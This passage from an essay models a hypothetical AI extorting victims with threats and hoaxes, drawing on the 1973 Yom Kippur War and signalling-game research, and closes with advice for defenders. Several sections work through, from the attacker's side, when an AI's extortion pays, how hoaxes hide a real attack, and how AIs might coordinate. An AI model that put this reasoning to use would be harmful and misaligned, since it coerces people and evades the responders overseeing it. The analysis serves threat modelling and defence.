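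In late September, Egypt mobilised about 140,000 reservists for another exercise, then released many of them two days before the war. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, a senior Israeli intelligence officer said on October 3 that the build-up was an exercise and reminded the prime minister that his service had been right in May. Israel's plans assumed at least two days' warning of an attack. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, sent a definite alert only about ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, and the alert gave the wrong hour.

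The earlier alarms probably helped Egypt, but the official Israeli inquiry mainly blamed a fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose. Israeli officials also dismissed a personal warning from King Hussein of Jordan and a CIA report that Syria was ready to attack, neither of which depended on interpreting Egypt's exercises. The false alarm in May therefore seems to have strengthened an existing belief rather than created it. An AI might benefit in the same way if responders already assumed that AI threats were always empty. It would also have to take into account that Egypt never announced its attack and took great care to hide it.

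Egypt eventually got much of what it wanted. Its troops held land east of the Suez Canal until the end of the war, and Israel later returned the Sinai Peninsula in exchange for recognition. But Egypt had an army in place and could offer peace. Israel immediately fought back, and its defence minister put the country's nuclear missiles on alert.

### What is left to demand after an attack?

An AI that had prepared only one attack would have nothing left to threaten the victim with after using it. The victim would know that the AI had been dangerous, but would have a reason to pay only if it believed the AI could attack again. Suppose the victim sees a 20% chance that the AI can do so, and expects that an AI with this ability would attack 90% of the time after a refusal and 50% of the time after a payment. Paying would then reduce the chance of harm by only 8 percentage points, which is too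 little if the demand is worth meeting only for a reduction of at least 10 points.

The first attack could still be useful as a demonstration to other victims. Kreps and Wilson (1982) note in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that people who expect a series of encounters may try to look tough early on. Earlier models did not produce this behaviour when the series had a known end, but Kreps and Wilson showed that even a little uncertainty about a player's motives can make looking tough worthwhile. An AI might attack early for this reason, but a government that expected more extortionists would have the same reason to refuse the first one.

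The victim could also retaliate. Suppose the AI demands 1,000 and threatens a second harm of 10,000. The victim thinks the chance of that harm is 60% if it refuses and 20% if it pays, so its expected loss is 6,000 if it refuses and 3,000 if it pays, including the payment. If spending 1,500 to hunt down the AI would cut the chance of harm to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 2,500. Hunting it down would also prevent later demands. This option is much weaker if the AI has many copies or nobody knows where it is running, but an attack by the AI gives investigators more evidence and everyone more reason to help them.

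### Several independent AIs

If several AIs were making threats, one AI's hoaxes could ruin another's extortion. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, a truthful group's threat is about 50% credible when there is a 1% chance of a prank at any quiet moment. If ten independent AIs each had a 1% chance of sending a hoax at such a moment, credibility would fall to just under 10% and victims would stop paying. Each AI would get the full benefit of its own hoaxes but share the damage to credibility with the others.

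An AI that only wanted to hide an attack might welcome other AIs' hoaxes, since they would occupy responders without any effort on its part. The presence of many AIs therefore seems to favour concealment over extortion. The exception would be after one of them carried out a real attack, when the others could make their threats more credible by claiming to be the attacker, as the gang that falsely claimed to be the IRA did.

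An AI also couldn't promise restraint on behalf of other AIs. In the earlier example, where the victim was fairly confident of the sender's capability, resolve and assurance, paying lowered the chance of harm by 25 percentage points. Now suppose that nine other AIs each had a 10% chance of exploiting the same weakness, whether or not the victim paid. Paying would then lower the chance of harm by slightly less than 10 points, and the victim should refuse.

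AIs that could read one another's programs might agree to stop sending hoaxes as long as the others did too, using the kind of conditional commitment that *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes. But the agreement would need to include nearly everyone who could send a convincing threat, and human pranksters would not join. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had trouble enforcing much simpler rules among themselves.

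### How better checking changes the incentive to lie

Responders can sometimes use evidence in or around a message to tell that it is false. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add an imperfect lie detector to a signalling game. The sender knows which of two situations is real, sends a message about it, and wants the receiver to guess wrong. The detector raises an alarm at some lies and, by mistake, at some true messages. The receiver sees the message and any alarm before guessing.

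If one situation is overwhelmingly likely from the start, the receiver does best to ignore both. When the two are more evenly balanced, the sender's behaviour depends on which errors the detector makes. A detector that misses fewer lies than it falsely accuses true messages leads senders mostly to tell the truth. A more cautious detector, which rarely makes a false accusation but misses more lies, leads them mostly to lie. These are the results from the model's formulas when both situations are equally likely and equally important:

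| Detector | Lies that raise an alarm | True messages that raise an alarm | How often the sender tells the truth | How often the receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | No single rate | 80% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 75% |

The receiver does equally well with the cautious and aggressive detectors, even though the sender lies seven times as often with the cautious one. A receiver who expects most messages to be lies can learn from them by believing the opposite. Making senders more honest is therefore not a good goal in itself. Using numerical examples rather than a proof, Pawlick and colleagues suggest that the receiver does best with a balanced detector.

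Detection can also help the sender. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games*, model a defender who disguises real computers as decoys and decoys as real computers. In their model, evidence of the disguise always helped the intruder and sometimes helped the defender too, because the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

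The model suits a sender of decoys, who wants responders to be wrong, but it poorly fits an extortionist who can carry out the threat, wants the victim to know the truth and would welcome a good test. Suppose a test passes 90% of real threats and 5% of empty ones. If a threat with 1% credibility passes, its credibility rises to about 15%, above the 10% concession threshold. Better checking could therefore discourage bluffs and decoys while making real extortion more profitable, unless it also helped responders stop the attack.

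### What defenders can do

Defenders should give most weight to evidence that only a sender with a real capability could produce, and much less to the sender's name, signature or tone. The quick check in the earlier example raised the chance of finding the one real attack among 400 threats from 5% to 49%. Even if the check wrongly ruled out the real threat one time in ten, the chance would still be 44%. But the check takes specialists' time, delays the search somewhat, and could lead defenders to dismiss a real threat with more confidence than before.

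Ideas about what an attacker needs can also go out of date. Israel thought Egypt would not fight until it had long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli cities. But by the summer of 1973, Egypt's president had decided that anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance across the canal. Brookings says Israel's own source reported this. An AI might likewise find an easier way to do harm than its assessors had considered. A second team could catch such mistakes, but only if it were willing to disagree with the first. The inquiry into the 1973 war recommended giving other Israeli agencies the ability to challenge military intelligence, but in Lebanon nine years later, the problem was that military intelligence did not want to challenge the Mossad.

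Victims and responders should also share reports quickly, so that victims know when many others have been threatened too and responders learn about proof that only one victim has seen. But reporting can expose a company's weaknesses to more people, and the sender may punish the company for talking. Sharing can also spread mistakes. In 1973 American officials had many of the same clues as Israel but assumed that "the Israelis know best", as the defence secretary of the time later put it. Sharing the messages and evidence themselves is therefore safer than passing on only a conclusion.

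Keeping some responders in reserve protects against an unannounced attack. In the earlier discovery example, holding back a quarter of them was enough to make decoys useless. But a reserve also lowers the chance of finding an attack that the sender did announce. If 5 of 20 teams stay in reserve, that chance falls from 5% to 3.75% when there are 400 threats, and from 50% to 37.5% when there are 40. The drop in percentage points is therefore smallest when there are the most threats, but somebody has to fund the reserve in quiet years too.

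Responders can also take modest precautions before they agree on whether a threat is real. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, still thought war unlikely after King Hussein's warning, but he sent reinforcements that doubled Israel's tank strength on the Golan Heights, on the border with Syria. Brookings credits that decision with averting defeat on that front.
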